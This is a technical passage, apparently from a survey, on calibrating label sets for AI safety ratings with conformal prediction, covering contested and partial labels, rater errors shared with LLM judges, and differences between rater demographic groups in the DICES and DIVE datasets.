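| Reply | Judge's shares for levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Response set | Best label's score | Worst label's score |
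|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greets the user | 97%, 3%, 0%, 0% | {0} | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Recommends tea for a cough | 46%, 42%, 10%, 2% | {0, 1} | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Describes a weapon in a story | 80%, 12%, 3%, 5% | {0, 3} | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The team then sets the threshold as usual. If it uses the worst labels, the new item's label set contains its whole response set with probability at least 1 − α, because if the least likely acceptable label scores below the threshold, all the others do too. If it uses the best labels, the label set contains at least one acceptable label with probability at least 1 − α.

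These targets can lead to very different records. In the running example, suppose that both labels are acceptable for every contested item:

| What the label set must contain | Coverage with majority labels alone | Items that need both labels for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The majority label | 100% | 0% |
| One random rater's answer | 88% | 5% |
| At least one acceptable label | 100% | 0% |
| Every acceptable label | 70% | 20% |

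If sets are required to contain every acceptable label, the pipeline must show two-thirds of the disputes. How much this enlarges the sets depends on the judge. In the story about a weapon, the judge nearly always answers 0, so the worst acceptable label has a score of 0.95. If more than 10% of calibration items are like this, the threshold will be at least 0.95, and most sets will contain labels that nobody would accept.

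Requiring only one acceptable label gives small sets, but they can hide a danger. For the story, the set {0} counts as a success even though the rater also accepted 3. *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves the guarantee for this approach. One of its examples is a shop that wants to stock at least one brand each customer likes. The approach also suits a safety team that needs one defensible verdict, but not a team that needs to know whether someone could reasonably call the reply unsafe.

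The smallest set with at least one acceptable label can even omit the most widely accepted label. An example from Cauchois and colleagues, with their labels read as severity levels, has this distribution of response sets for one reply:

| Response set | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 30% |
| {1, 3} | 25% |
| {2} | 20% |
| {3} | 15% |
| {1} | 10% |

Level 1 is acceptable to 65% of the raters, more than any other level. But {2, 3} contains an acceptable label for 90% of them, and no other pair covers as many. A reader of the record would probably take {2, 3} to mean that level 1 was unacceptable.

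### When one label in the set is the hidden truth

Sometimes a response set means that the rater knows the right label is in it but can't tell which one it is. For example, a chemist may be sure that a recipe is dangerous but unsure whether its severity is 2 or 3. Machine learning researchers call such data partial labels. The team wants its label set to contain the true label, although nobody has identified that label in the calibration data.

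Cauchois and colleagues prove that this goal is nearly as demanding as covering the whole response set. Suppose every calibration item has the partial label {2, 3}. The data would look the same whether the truth were always 2 or always 3. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both cases has to include each of these levels at least 90% of the time, so its sets contain at least 1.8 labels on average. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. To get smaller sets with a guarantee, the team needs some items with known answers or an assumption about how the extra labels arise.

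Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues (2023) prove in *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data* that the worst-label score does guarantee coverage of the hidden truth. The truth can't have a higher score than the worst label in the set, so the threshold is at least as high as it would be with known labels. They compared this score with several alternatives on image data with artificial extra labels and on five real datasets. The table shows coverage and average set size for three of the real datasets, with a 90% coverage target.

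| | BirdSong | MSRCv2 | Soccer Player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in total | 13 | 23 | 171 |
| Candidate labels per item | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Worst candidate's score | 100%, 13.0 | 99%, 21.4 | 99%, 150.3 |
| Average of the candidates' scores | 89%, 2.1 | 66%, 2.9 | 75%, 20.7 |
| Best candidate's score | 84%, 1.6 | 63%, 2.2 | 73%, 16.1 |

Calibrating on the worst (highest) candidate score for each item produced BirdSong sets that contained every label. Some wrong candidates had very high scores, which raised the threshold for every item and made the sets far larger than the two or three candidates per item. Calibrating on the best (lowest) candidate score produced small sets that often missed the true label. The classifier was right on only about half of the test items in MSRCv2 and Soccer Player, so the candidate it ranked first was often wrong. That candidate has a low score even when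 it is wrong, which makes the threshold too low.

Averaging the candidates' scores was a reasonable compromise on BirdSong but failed badly on the other two datasets. Javanmardi and colleagues prove that averaging works if the classifier gives the true label a probability of at least one divided by the number of candidates. With two candidates, that means at least 50% for every calibration item, which is a demanding requirement for contested items.

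Safety ratings may be a little easier than these results suggest, because a rater's second label for a chatbot reply is usually plausible rather than random. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images with 10 labels, the worst-candidate sets contained all 10 labels when the extra candidates were random. When the extra candidates were labels that another classifier rated as plausible, the sets averaged 6.4 labels, which is still wide.

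In a later study, *Conformal Prediction for Partial Label Learning*, Gong, Bisht and Xu state a much better result, that their sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. They calibrate on the candidate label that the classifier scores highest. Their proof assumes that this label is either the true one or one chosen at random from the others. But because the classifier's scores determine the choice, the errors favor labels that it wrongly scores highly. The proof therefore doesn't cover their method.

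Gong and colleagues report set sizes but no measured coverage, so their experiments don't settle the matter. For one classifier on a dataset with 10 labels, the average set shrank from 2.96 labels to 1.06 as the chance of adding each wrong label to the candidates rose from 10% to 90%. With more candidates, the classifier's top-ranked label is more likely to be among them, so the calibration scores fall. If every label were a candidate, the classifier would in effect be calibrated against its own predictions. Gong and colleagues expected the sets to shrink, but sets that get smaller as the data get less informative are unlikely to keep their coverage.

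### Sets of label distributions

A credal set contains label distributions instead of labels, so it keeps the proportions that a label set loses. With two labels, it is often a range, such as "between 40% and 70% of raters would call this reply unsafe".

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, show how to calibrate credal sets. They train a model to predict the distribution of raters' answers for each item. The score is the distance between the predicted and observed distributions, and the threshold is computed from the calibration items' scores in the usual way. The credal set for a new item contains every distribution whose distance from the prediction is at most the threshold. For example, if the model predicts that 55% of raters would answer "unsafe" and the threshold is 15 percentage points, the credal set is the range from 40% to 70%. Across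 many items, at least 90% of such ranges should contain the share of "unsafe" answers that a comparable panel would give.

Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The items were selected from those that had divided an earlier panel of five. Of the 3,113 items, they used 500 for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training, and repeated this with 10 random splits. They tried five scores, including several measures of distance, and average coverage was at or above the target for all of them, as the theory predicts. Since ChaosNLI consists of hard cases, this is good evidence that the method works on contested language tasks. But few safety datasets have 100 ratings per item.

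With fewer raters, the observed vote shares are rough estimates of the population's distribution, and the formal guarantee applies to the estimates. Javanmardi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known true distributions, estimating each one from 1, 5, 10 or 100 sampled labels. The credal sets contained the true distribution at the target rate in almost every setting, even with one label per item. Noise in the estimates increases the distances in the calibration set, which raises the threshold and makes the credal sets larger. The sets shrink as the number of labels grows.

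They also prove a guarantee for the true distribution if the team adds a margin to the threshold for sampling error. For an evenly divided item with two labels, keeping the chance of a larger error to 5% would take a margin of about 10 percentage points with 100 raters. With five raters, the margin would be about 50 points, and the range would exclude almost nothing. A team with a small panel therefore has to rely on the experimental result, which came from simulated raters who drew their answers independently from one distribution.

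A pipeline may still need labels rather than a credal set. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) convert a credal set into the smallest set of labels that has a probability of at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the credal set. If between 2% and 8% of raters would answer "unsafe" and δ is 0.1, the label set is {safe}, because the probability of "safe" is at least 92%. If the range is 40% to 70%, the label set contains both labels. Overall coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or 90.25% when α and δ are both 0.05.

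Caprio and colleagues tested this on artificial data, on dermatology cases with three risk levels, and on photographs of airplanes, cars and birds. Coverage was above the target on all three. The label sets were mostly smaller than those from an earlier method of converting credal sets into labels, but the experiments didn't include Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which generally gives smaller sets than that earlier method. A team that only wants label sets has no clear reason to build credal sets first.

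Their score also creates a problem for contested items, because every non-empty credal set built with it includes unanimous agreement on the classifier's top label. The score is the classifier's average confidence in the labels, weighted by the distribution under test, so it is always highest when all raters choose that top label. Suppose the classifier gives "unsafe" 55% and "safe" 45%, and the credal set contains every distribution that scores at least 50%. A distribution with an "unsafe" share of u scores 0.45 + 0.1u, so the set contains every share from 50% to 100%.

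This changes the meaning of a finding by Caprio and colleagues. For two dermatology cases, the credal set included complete agreement on "medium" risk, and they inferred that more data might remove all the uncertainty. With this score, the same inference would follow for any item with a non-empty credal set, however divided its raters were. The distance scores that Javanmardi and colleagues use don't have this limitation. A range from 40% to 70% rules out unanimous agreement, so it can show that a reply is contested.

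## Does the guarantee survive raters who share a mistake?

Calibration makes label sets contain the raters' label at a chosen rate, whether or not the raters are right. That is enough when the reference label is somebody's opinion, but some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on the raters. Suppose a chatbot drafts a message containing a phrase that one gang uses as a death threat. Raters who don't know the code read the phrase as a friendly greeting, and all of them mark the reply safe.

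### A floor for coverage of the truth

Let 1 − α be the coverage of the raters' label, and let ε be the probability that this label differs from the true one. If the set contains the raters' label and the raters are right, the set contains the truth. It can therefore miss the truth only if it misses the raters' label or the raters are wrong. The probability that at least one of these happens is no more than α + ε, so

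P(the label set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α − ε.

With α = 0.05 and a 10% mismatch, the floor is 85%. It holds no matter what mistakes the raters make or on which items.

Coverage can fall all the way to the floor. In this made-up case, a pipeline has calibrated for 95% coverage on 1,000 replies and records only the LLM judge's top label for each one:

| Replies | Raters | Judge | Set contains the raters' label | Set contains the true label |
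|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | Right | Wrong | No | No |
| 100 | Wrong | Makes the same mistake | Yes | No |

The team measures 95% coverage against the raters' labels and sees no reason to add a second label to any set, but 15% of the sets miss the true label. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) reached the lower bound on coverage in a simulation. Their algorithm searched for the most damaging way to change 5% of the labels. With a 90% target, coverage of the true labels dropped to about 85%.

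A team that knows ε can correct for the mismatch by subtracting ε from α. To cover the truth 90% of the time despite a 4% mismatch, it would calibrate for 94%. Einbinder and colleagues print this correction with a plus sign, which would lower coverage further, so the sign must be a mistake. The correction also makes the label sets larger. With a 10% mismatch and a 95% target, α would have to be negative, and the team could guarantee the target only by including every label in every set.

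### Why random errors usually widen the sets

Careless slips tend to have the opposite effect. Suppose the raters are again wrong about 100 of the 1,000 replies, but the judge is right about those 100 and wrong about 50 others. The judge's top label matches the truth for 950 replies and the raters' label for only 850. To cover 95% of the raters' labels, the threshold has to rise until the sets include another 100 of the raters' labels. Many of these added labels are wrong, but adding labels to a set can't remove the true one, so coverage of the truth is at least 95% and may be higher.

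In *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) found this effect in CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each photograph, which differed from the majority label about 5% of the time. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%, and the sets grew. The set for one photograph of a car went from {car} to {car, ship, cat}. They found a similar result with ratings of the attractiveness of photographs. Intervals calibrated on the average score of 10 people were wider than needed to cover the average of about 200.

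They prove that coverage of the truth is at least 1 − α if the raters' labels tend to have higher scores than the true labels. More exactly, for every possible threshold, a rater's label must be no more likely than the true label to score below it. Label errors meet this condition if two things hold:

- The errors make the probabilities of the labels more equal without changing their order.
- The sets contain the labels that raters are most likely to give.

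A team can't check the general condition from its ratings, because it involves the scores of the unknown true labels. The condition also doesn't hold for every kind of error. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, for any distribution of label errors that differs from the truth, calibrating on the wrong labels lowers coverage for some score.

### Errors that narrow the sets

Their simulations include several realistic failures. With ten classes, 5% wrong labels and a 90% target, random errors raised an ideal classifier's coverage to about 94%. When they instead labelled items from the rarest class as the most common class, coverage fell below 90%. Their example is a medical dataset in which annotators mark rare abnormal cases as normal. The equivalent in safety is an unsafe reply that raters mark safe, as with the coded threat.

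For numerical labels, errors that pulled values towards the average made the intervals too narrow. Raters who avoid both ends of a severity scale could cause the same problem.

One of the most damaging patterns changed labels only for items the classifier had got wrong, replacing them with the label the classifier preferred. The classifier's mistakes therefore looked correct during calibration. Coverage fell to about 85% when the score was 1 minus the label's probability, and to about 87% with adaptive prediction sets. Einbinder and colleagues consider such patterns unlikely outside a malicious attack.

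That seems reasonable for people labeling photographs, but not for a pipeline in which LLMs supply both the scores and the calibration labels. If the LLM raters share the judge's blind spots, their labels will be wrong in the same places and in the same direction. The 100 shared mistakes in the table are of this kind. Kohli's nine judges often made the same mistakes, which suggests that such overlap can be large.

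In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, the LLM judges' label lacked majority support among the human raters for about 17% of responses. If the human majority label is the true one, sets that contain the LLM label 95% of the time could contain the true label as little as 78% of the time on borderline responses like those in the benchmark. Coverage should be higher on ordinary outputs.

Using one model family for the scores and another for the calibration labels should reduce shared mistakes. Human calibration labels should reduce them more, provided the labelers don't see the judge's answer first.

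### Correcting for known error rates

If the team knows how often raters make each kind of error, it can estimate coverage of the truth and move the threshold. The simplest version is in Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*. They assume that, with probability ε, a label drawn at random from all K labels replaces the true one. A random label falls inside a set with a probability equal to the set's share of the label space. For any threshold, therefore,

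coverage of raters' labels = (1 − ε) × coverage of true labels + ε × (average set size / K).

The team can measure everything except coverage of the true labels, so it can solve for that. Take a four-level severity scale with ε = 0.1, and suppose that sets calibrated for 90% contain 1.5 labels on average. Coverage of the truth is then

(0.9 − 0.1 × 1.5/4) / 0.9 = 95.8%.

The sets are larger than necessary. Suppose a lower threshold gives sets that average 1.2 labels and contain the raters' label 84% of the time. By the same formula, those sets contain the true label 90% of the time, so the team can use that threshold instead.

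The formula uses estimates, so a formal guarantee requires a safety margin. With 1,000 calibration items, ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of an unlucky calibration set, the margin is 5.7 percentage points. The team would have to aim for an estimated 95.7% coverage to guarantee 90%, which is about what it had before the correction. With 10,000 items the margin falls to 1.8 points, and the correction becomes worthwhile. Penso and colleagues found the margin larger than necessary in practice, because their method reached the desired coverage without it.

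Real raters rarely make errors uniformly, and they may overlook threats more often than they imagine them. A more general correction uses a table of error rates like the one in Dawid and Skene's model. Suppose that raters miss 20% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. At some threshold, the team finds these numbers per 1,000 replies:

| | Rated unsafe | Rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 125 | 875 |
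| Replies whose set contains "unsafe" | 81 | 189 |

Let U be the number of truly unsafe replies whose sets contain "unsafe", and let S be the number of truly safe ones. The error rates give two equations:

0.8U + 0.05S = 81

0.2U + 0.95S = 189

The solution is U = 90 and S = 180. Applying the same error rates to the top row shows that 100 of the 1,000 replies are truly unsafe, so 90% of them have "unsafe" in their set. Without the correction, the team would calculate 81 of 125, or 65%, and would enlarge its sets unnecessarily.

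The method, like *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, assumes that a rater's answer depends only on the item's true label. Under this assumption, raters miss 20% of coded threats and 20% of explicit ones. But suppose the 20 unsafe replies that raters missed are all coded threats, and the judge misses them too, so none of their sets contains "unsafe". Of the other 80 unsafe replies, 72 have sets that contain it, so true coverage is 72%. The numbers in the table could still be the same, if the 81 were 72 unsafe and 9 safe replies and the 189 were all safe replies, and the correction would still give 90%.

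Without that assumption, *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* shows only that label errors can raise or lower coverage, by an amount that depends on the unknown true scores. The paper's method, which uses the assumption, kept coverage at the target on CIFAR-10H and produced smaller sets than standard calibration.

Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage*, improve on this when the goal is coverage averaged over all items. They point out that extending the earlier method directly would require a margin that depends on the number of items in the rarest class, while their own depends on the whole calibration set. For errors that replace labels at random, their margin is at most 4 points with 1,000 items and 1.3 points with 10,000, regardless of the number of labels.

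Bortolotti and colleagues accept that real data may not satisfy the assumption exactly, but say it would be unclear how to adapt to label errors without it. They also assume that the error rates are known. The rates are known when someone deliberately scrambles labels to protect privacy, but a safety team usually has to estimate them, and estimates based on agreement between raters miss the mistakes raters share.

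### Reweighting and filling in doubtful labels

Sometimes a team knows which calibration labels are dependable. If it discards the rest, the remaining labels may come mostly from easy items. Suppose short and long conversations are equally common, and the team has verified labels for 90% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, or 60% overall. Weighting each verified short conversation by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and each verified long one by 0.6/0.3 = 2 makes long conversations count for half of the total again.

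*Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (2024) extends this to cases where the information that explains the bad labels, such as the time a rater took, exists only for the calibration items. The method calculates the threshold that each calibration item would need if it were new, then uses one near the top of that range. The guarantee holds only with the true weights, although coverage in the paper's experiments stayed above the target with estimated weights.

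Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, studied what happens when the weights are wrong. Even large errors in the weights often do no harm if the dependable labels give enough coverage without weights. But when the team needs the weights because coverage is too low without them, the weights have to be nearly right. On one set of medical expense records, coverage with estimated weights remained below the 90% target.

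Their alternative is to fill in the doubtful labels. A second model predicts the true label from the item and the extra information. The team then adds to each prediction an error drawn at random from the model's errors on similar items with known labels. Feldman and colleagues tested this on five datasets after removing 20% of the labels. Filling in the bare predictions made the intervals too narrow, because it removed the natural variation in the labels. Adding the random errors raised coverage to 90%, as did reweighting with estimated weights in this test. The guarantee for filling in labels assumes that the second model is accurate enough and that its errors depend only on the extra information.

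Combining the intervals from reweighting, filling in and plain calibration on the dependable labels gives wider intervals, but they reach the target if the assumptions of at least one method hold.

These experiments involved numerical quantities rather than safety labels. A bigger problem is that both methods require doubtful labels to be identified. When every rater overlooks a coded threat, nothing marks the label as doubtful, so it enters the calibration as a clean one.

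### Two worlds with the same ratings

No method can repair a shared mistake from the ratings alone. The proof compares two worlds. In world A, the phrase in the drafted message is a harmless greeting, and the raters are right to call the reply safe. In world B, the phrase is a death threat, and every rater misses it. The replies, the ratings and the judge's scores are the same in both worlds, so a method that uses only these can't tell which world it is in.

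1. The pipeline receives the same data in both worlds, so it records each possible set with the same probability in both.
2. To have 95% coverage on replies with this phrase in world A, the pipeline must include "safe" at least 95% of the time.
3. To have 95% coverage on them in world B, it must include "unsafe" at least 95% of the time.
4. Each label is therefore missing at most 5% of the time, so both are present at least 90% of the time.

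A pipeline with 95% coverage in both worlds must record {safe, unsafe} for at least 90% of these replies, even though every rater called them safe. A pipeline that always records {safe} has 100% coverage on them in world A and 0% in world B. Conformal prediction will normally record {safe} if the judge is confident, since the calibration labels for similar replies are all "safe".

Adding raters of the same kind makes the problem worse. Suppose 10% of replies are unsafe, and each rater passes 90% of safe replies and 20% of unsafe ones. If ten raters all answer "safe", the Dawid-Skene calculation gives odds of about 31 million to one that the reply is safe. In world B, the last nine ratings added no information, because anyone who didn't know the code would have given the same answer. A rater who knew the code would answer differently in the two worlds, but a majority vote would discard her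 answer.

Someone could invent a world B for almost any reply, so a team that wanted protection against every such world would have to put both labels in nearly every set. Using evidence from outside the ratings is more sensible.

### Anchors settled by other evidence

An anchor set is a small group of items whose true labels come from a source that doesn't share the raters' blind spots. The team can run code to see whether it is exploitable, or ask someone who knows the slang what a suspicious phrase means. The people who wrote a policy can settle whether it forbids veiled threats, but they may not know what the phrase means, so one item can need two sources.

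The team should choose its anchors at random from all items, including those on which the raters agreed. Many pipelines send only disagreements to adjudication, which can't uncover a mistake that every rater made. *Guarding with Judgment* partly avoided this problem by also reviewing cases where two people agreed but a model's assessment contradicted them. This still misses cases where the model made the same mistake as the people.

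Suppose the raters' label is wrong for 8 of 200 random anchors, or 4%. With 95% confidence, the mismatch rate is below about 7.1%, so sets that cover the raters' label 95% of the time contain the true label at least about 88% of the time. The team can also count how many of the anchors' sets contain the true label. If 190 of the 200 do, coverage is at least about 92% with the same confidence. The count gives a higher floor here because the first calculation assumes that a set misses the true label whenever the raters are wrong.

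Small anchor sets are weak evidence about rare dangers. If the raters made no mistakes on 200 anchors, the mismatch rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, if 4% of outputs are unsafe, raters could miss more than a third of the unsafe ones. If one output in 1,000 contains a coded threat, there is an 82% chance that the 200 anchors include none.

Planted items help with rare dangers. The team writes or collects replies whose true label it knows, such as coded threats that an expert has explained, and mixes them with ordinary work. If raters mark 30 of 40 planted threats as safe, the team knows that its panel misses about three quarters of this kind. Planted items test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. They also don't show how common such threats are among real outputs, so the team shouldn't add them to the calibration set as if they were ordinary replies.

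### A stated range for shared error

Where outside evidence is unavailable, the team can state how large a shared error it assumes and show how the result changes with that assumption. Medical researchers have a similar problem when recommending treatments, because nobody observes which treatment would have been best for a patient. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) calibrate on an algorithm's guesses of the best treatment. They then replace a share r of the guesses with random treatments, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets.

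A large enough r provably brings coverage up to the target if random treatments tend to have worse scores than the guesses and the true best treatments. But the r a team needs depends on the unobserved truth, so nobody can estimate it directly. In a simulation with four treatments, raising r from 0 to 0.1 increased the average set size from 1.49 to 1.63 treatments and the share of sets containing every best treatment from 82% to 93%.

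Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues reported the sets at r = 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment with six possible hormone doses. The middle doses stayed in the sets at all three values, while high doses dropped out as r fell. Reporting several values lets readers see which recommendations depend on how far they trust the guesses.

Random labels are a poor model of a shared mistake because they raise the threshold equally for every item. If the judge gives "unsafe" a probability of only 1% for the coded threat, nearly every other set would contain both labels before the threat's set gained "unsafe". Varying the assumed rate of shared misses and recalculating the floor is simpler.

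In the table below, 4% of replies are truly unsafe. The sets cover the raters' label at least 95% of the time, both overall and among the replies the raters mark unsafe. The raters' only errors are unsafe replies that they all mark safe.

| Shared misses, as a share of all outputs | Lowest coverage over all outputs | Lowest coverage of unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 94.8% | 90% |
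| 1% | 94% | 71% |
| 2% | 93% | 48% |

The last column is the share of unsafe outputs that the raters recognise, multiplied by 95%. At 2%, the raters recognise only half of the unsafe outputs. A team that reports only overall coverage might not notice the two-point loss.

Planted items can make the assumed range less arbitrary. If raters miss 75% of planted coded threats, and the team believes that such threats make up at most 0.5% of outputs, then shared misses make up at most about 0.4% of outputs. Coverage of unsafe outputs could then be as low as about 86%. The 0.5% is still a judgment, so the team should publish it next to the result so that readers who expect more coded threats can calculate a lower figure.

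## Can one set serve groups of raters who judge differently?

Label sets calibrated on a mixed pool of raters can reach their coverage target overall and still miss one group's answers far more often than another's. The size of the gap depends on how differently the groups judge, and the evidence on that is weaker than the most striking examples suggest.

### What the DICES ratings show

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, set out to measure such differences. Their raters all lived in the United States, and each answered 16 safety questions about each of the 350 conversations. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict on a conversation "unsafe". The team removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor-quality work, leaving 104 in ten race-gender groups of 4 to 16 people.

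The quality check changed the gender balance of the raters by removing 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. One of the warning signs was unusually frequent disagreement with other raters, although the team also inspected each case by hand. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises standard measures of reliability because a team can score better on them by dropping raters who judge differently.

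In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Either single-label set, {safe} or {unsafe}, would therefore miss most of the answers from one of these groups.

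That example is hand-picked, and the typical gap is much smaller. Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings of 252 people, including those who rated another 990 DICES conversations. Race alone had no clear effect with other characteristics held constant, and the chance of a large difference between men and women was only 38%. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. For example, East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Even so, letting race interact with gender, age and education raised the share of variation explained by the model's fixed factors only from 28% to 30%. The direction of the age effect is unclear, because older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the paper's text but fewer "unsafe" ones according to a figure caption.

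Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, asked whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. Their group association index is

agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else,

with a correction for chance in both parts. An index of 1 means that membership makes no difference. To test each result, they shuffled the raters' demographic details many times and checked how often a random group of the same size gave an equally extreme value. They found nothing significant for age or gender alone. White men had the highest index, 1.26, and theirs was the only one that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. But the pool contained only nine White men. The result is good evidence that these nine people judged alike and weak evidence about White men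 in general.

Groups also differ in how much their own members disagree. On average, 83.5% of the White men gave their group's most common answer to a conversation, compared with 63.3% of the nine Asian women. A pipeline that recorded only that answer for each group would therefore cover a random White man in the pool much more often than a random Asian woman. The Asian women would need more two-label sets to reach 90% coverage, even if the pipeline had their exact votes.

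Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, compared five LLMs with 112 of the DICES raters. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' average, higher than the median rater's 0.51. GPT-4 matched no race-gender group significantly better or worse than it matched random groups of the same size, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. For example, random groups the size of the Latine women's group gave correlations from 0.44 to 0.64. People within one group often varied as much as people in the whole pool. Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether White raters or another racial group had found a conversation more unsafe, and its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4 and may do better.

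### A larger study of images

The main follow-up is DIVE, presented in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) by a team that includes several of the DICES researchers. In the study, 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images on a five-point scale. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. The team deliberately favored images that had divided earlier raters.

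Group differences were real but small. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, the figures for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

DIVE used the same group association index, so the two studies are easy to compare:

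| Group | Raters in DICES | Index in DICES | Index in DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Latine women | 12 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Black women | 16 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| White women | 16 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.54 | 1.15 (South Asian), 1.05 (East Asian) |

Only Black women had a similar index in both studies. The most cohesive groups in DIVE were the two younger age groups of Black raters, with indices of 1.39 and 1.30. DIVE isn't an exact replication of DICES, because its raters judged images rather than conversations, but a team should be wary of choosing its groups from the DICES results alone.

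The differences in DIVE were larger for some kinds of content. Rastogi and colleagues simulated pairs of five-rater panels, with one panel drawn from a single group and the other from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latine and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel would probably have passed. Wang and colleagues suggest that women and non-White raters are more sensitive to harm in the kinds of images that more often depict them, which may explain these differences.

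Outvoted raters may still be applying the policy well. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the DIVE ratings. Of all the ethnic groups, Black raters gave severity scores that tracked the rest of the crowd's least closely. But on fine distinctions, Latine and East Asian raters were the ones who least closely matched trained raters following written guidelines. A severity score of 2 may therefore mean different things from different groups, which complicates pooling their scores.

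### How an average hides a group

Suppose group A supplies 80% of the ratings and the label sets cover its answers 95% of the time. Group B supplies 20%, and the sets cover its answers 70% of the time. The pooled coverage is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

The pipeline meets its 90% target exactly while missing nearly a third of group B's answers.

It could be worse. If a group supplies a share w of the ratings, pooled coverage of 1 − α guarantees that group only

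1 − α/w.

With a pooled target of 90%, coverage could fall as low as 50% for a group with a 20% share and to zero for a group with a 10% share. Raising the pooled target to 98% would guarantee group B 90% coverage, but it would make the sets larger for every reply.

Pooled coverage also depends on the weights chosen for the groups. With equal weights for A and B, the same sets would have a pooled coverage of 82.5%. DICES recruited similar numbers from several racial groups, so its pooled coverage would differ from that of a sample that mirrors the US population, even with the same label sets.

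### A separate threshold for each group

A team can instead calibrate separately for each group, as it can for each label. The reference label for group B is then the answer of a randomly chosen member of B, and the team sets B's threshold using only the scores of B's answers.

Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.70 for group A, 0.90 for group B, and 0.78 for the two groups pooled. If the LLM judge calls a reply unsafe in 15% of its runs, "unsafe" has a score of 0.85. The reply's set is then {safe} for group A and under pooled calibration, but {safe, unsafe} for group B.

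Group B's set is larger because the judge predicts B's answers less well on average, which gives B a higher threshold. The larger set doesn't mean that B is divided over this reply or considers it more dangerous. With one shared score, the group with the highest threshold gets the largest set for every reply, and that set contains all the others. The pipeline therefore can never record {safe} for A and {unsafe} for B, even when A considers the reply safe and B considers it unsafe.

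To record such a split, the pipeline needs a separate score for each group, for example from a model that predicts that group's answers. The evidence that models can make such predictions is poor so far. Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model which demographic group to represent, and its average correlation with the group's ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23. The improvement was similar for every group, so the model may not have learned what distinguishes them.

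Separate thresholds also require many more ratings. At a 90% coverage target, each group needs at least 9 rated calibration items to have a threshold at all, and far more to have a stable one. If each item gets one rating from a random member of the pool, a group that makes up 4% of the pool supplies about 40 ratings per 1,000 items. The group's actual coverage would then vary around 90% with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the whole pool.

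Having the same few people rate more items solves only part of the problem. The four multiracial women in DICES supplied 1,400 ratings, more than enough to set a threshold. But the resulting guarantee would cover only those four women's ratings of new items, and another multiracial woman might judge quite differently.

Collecting one rating per item from each of 30 groups takes 30,000 ratings for 1,000 items. At DIVE's approximate workload and pay of 50 items and $22.50 per person, this would take 600 people and cost $13,500. A single rating per item would cost $450.

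Rater groups can also overlap. With two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities, there are 71 groups if the team counts each characteristic and every combination. A young Black woman belongs to seven of them, each with its own threshold. The team can instead calibrate only the 30 narrowest groups, since 90% coverage in each implies at least 90% in any broader group they make up, but these groups have the fewest raters.

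### Three ways to record the result

A pipeline could store one set per group, combine those sets into their union, or store a pooled set with each group's measured coverage beside it. At a 90% target, they compare as follows:

| Record | What it guarantees | Result for the reply above |
|---|---|---|
| One set per group | Each group's set contains the answer of a random member of that group at least 90% of the time | A: {safe}; B: {safe, unsafe} |
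| Union of the sets | The one set contains the answer of a random member of any listed group at least 90% of the time | {safe, unsafe} |
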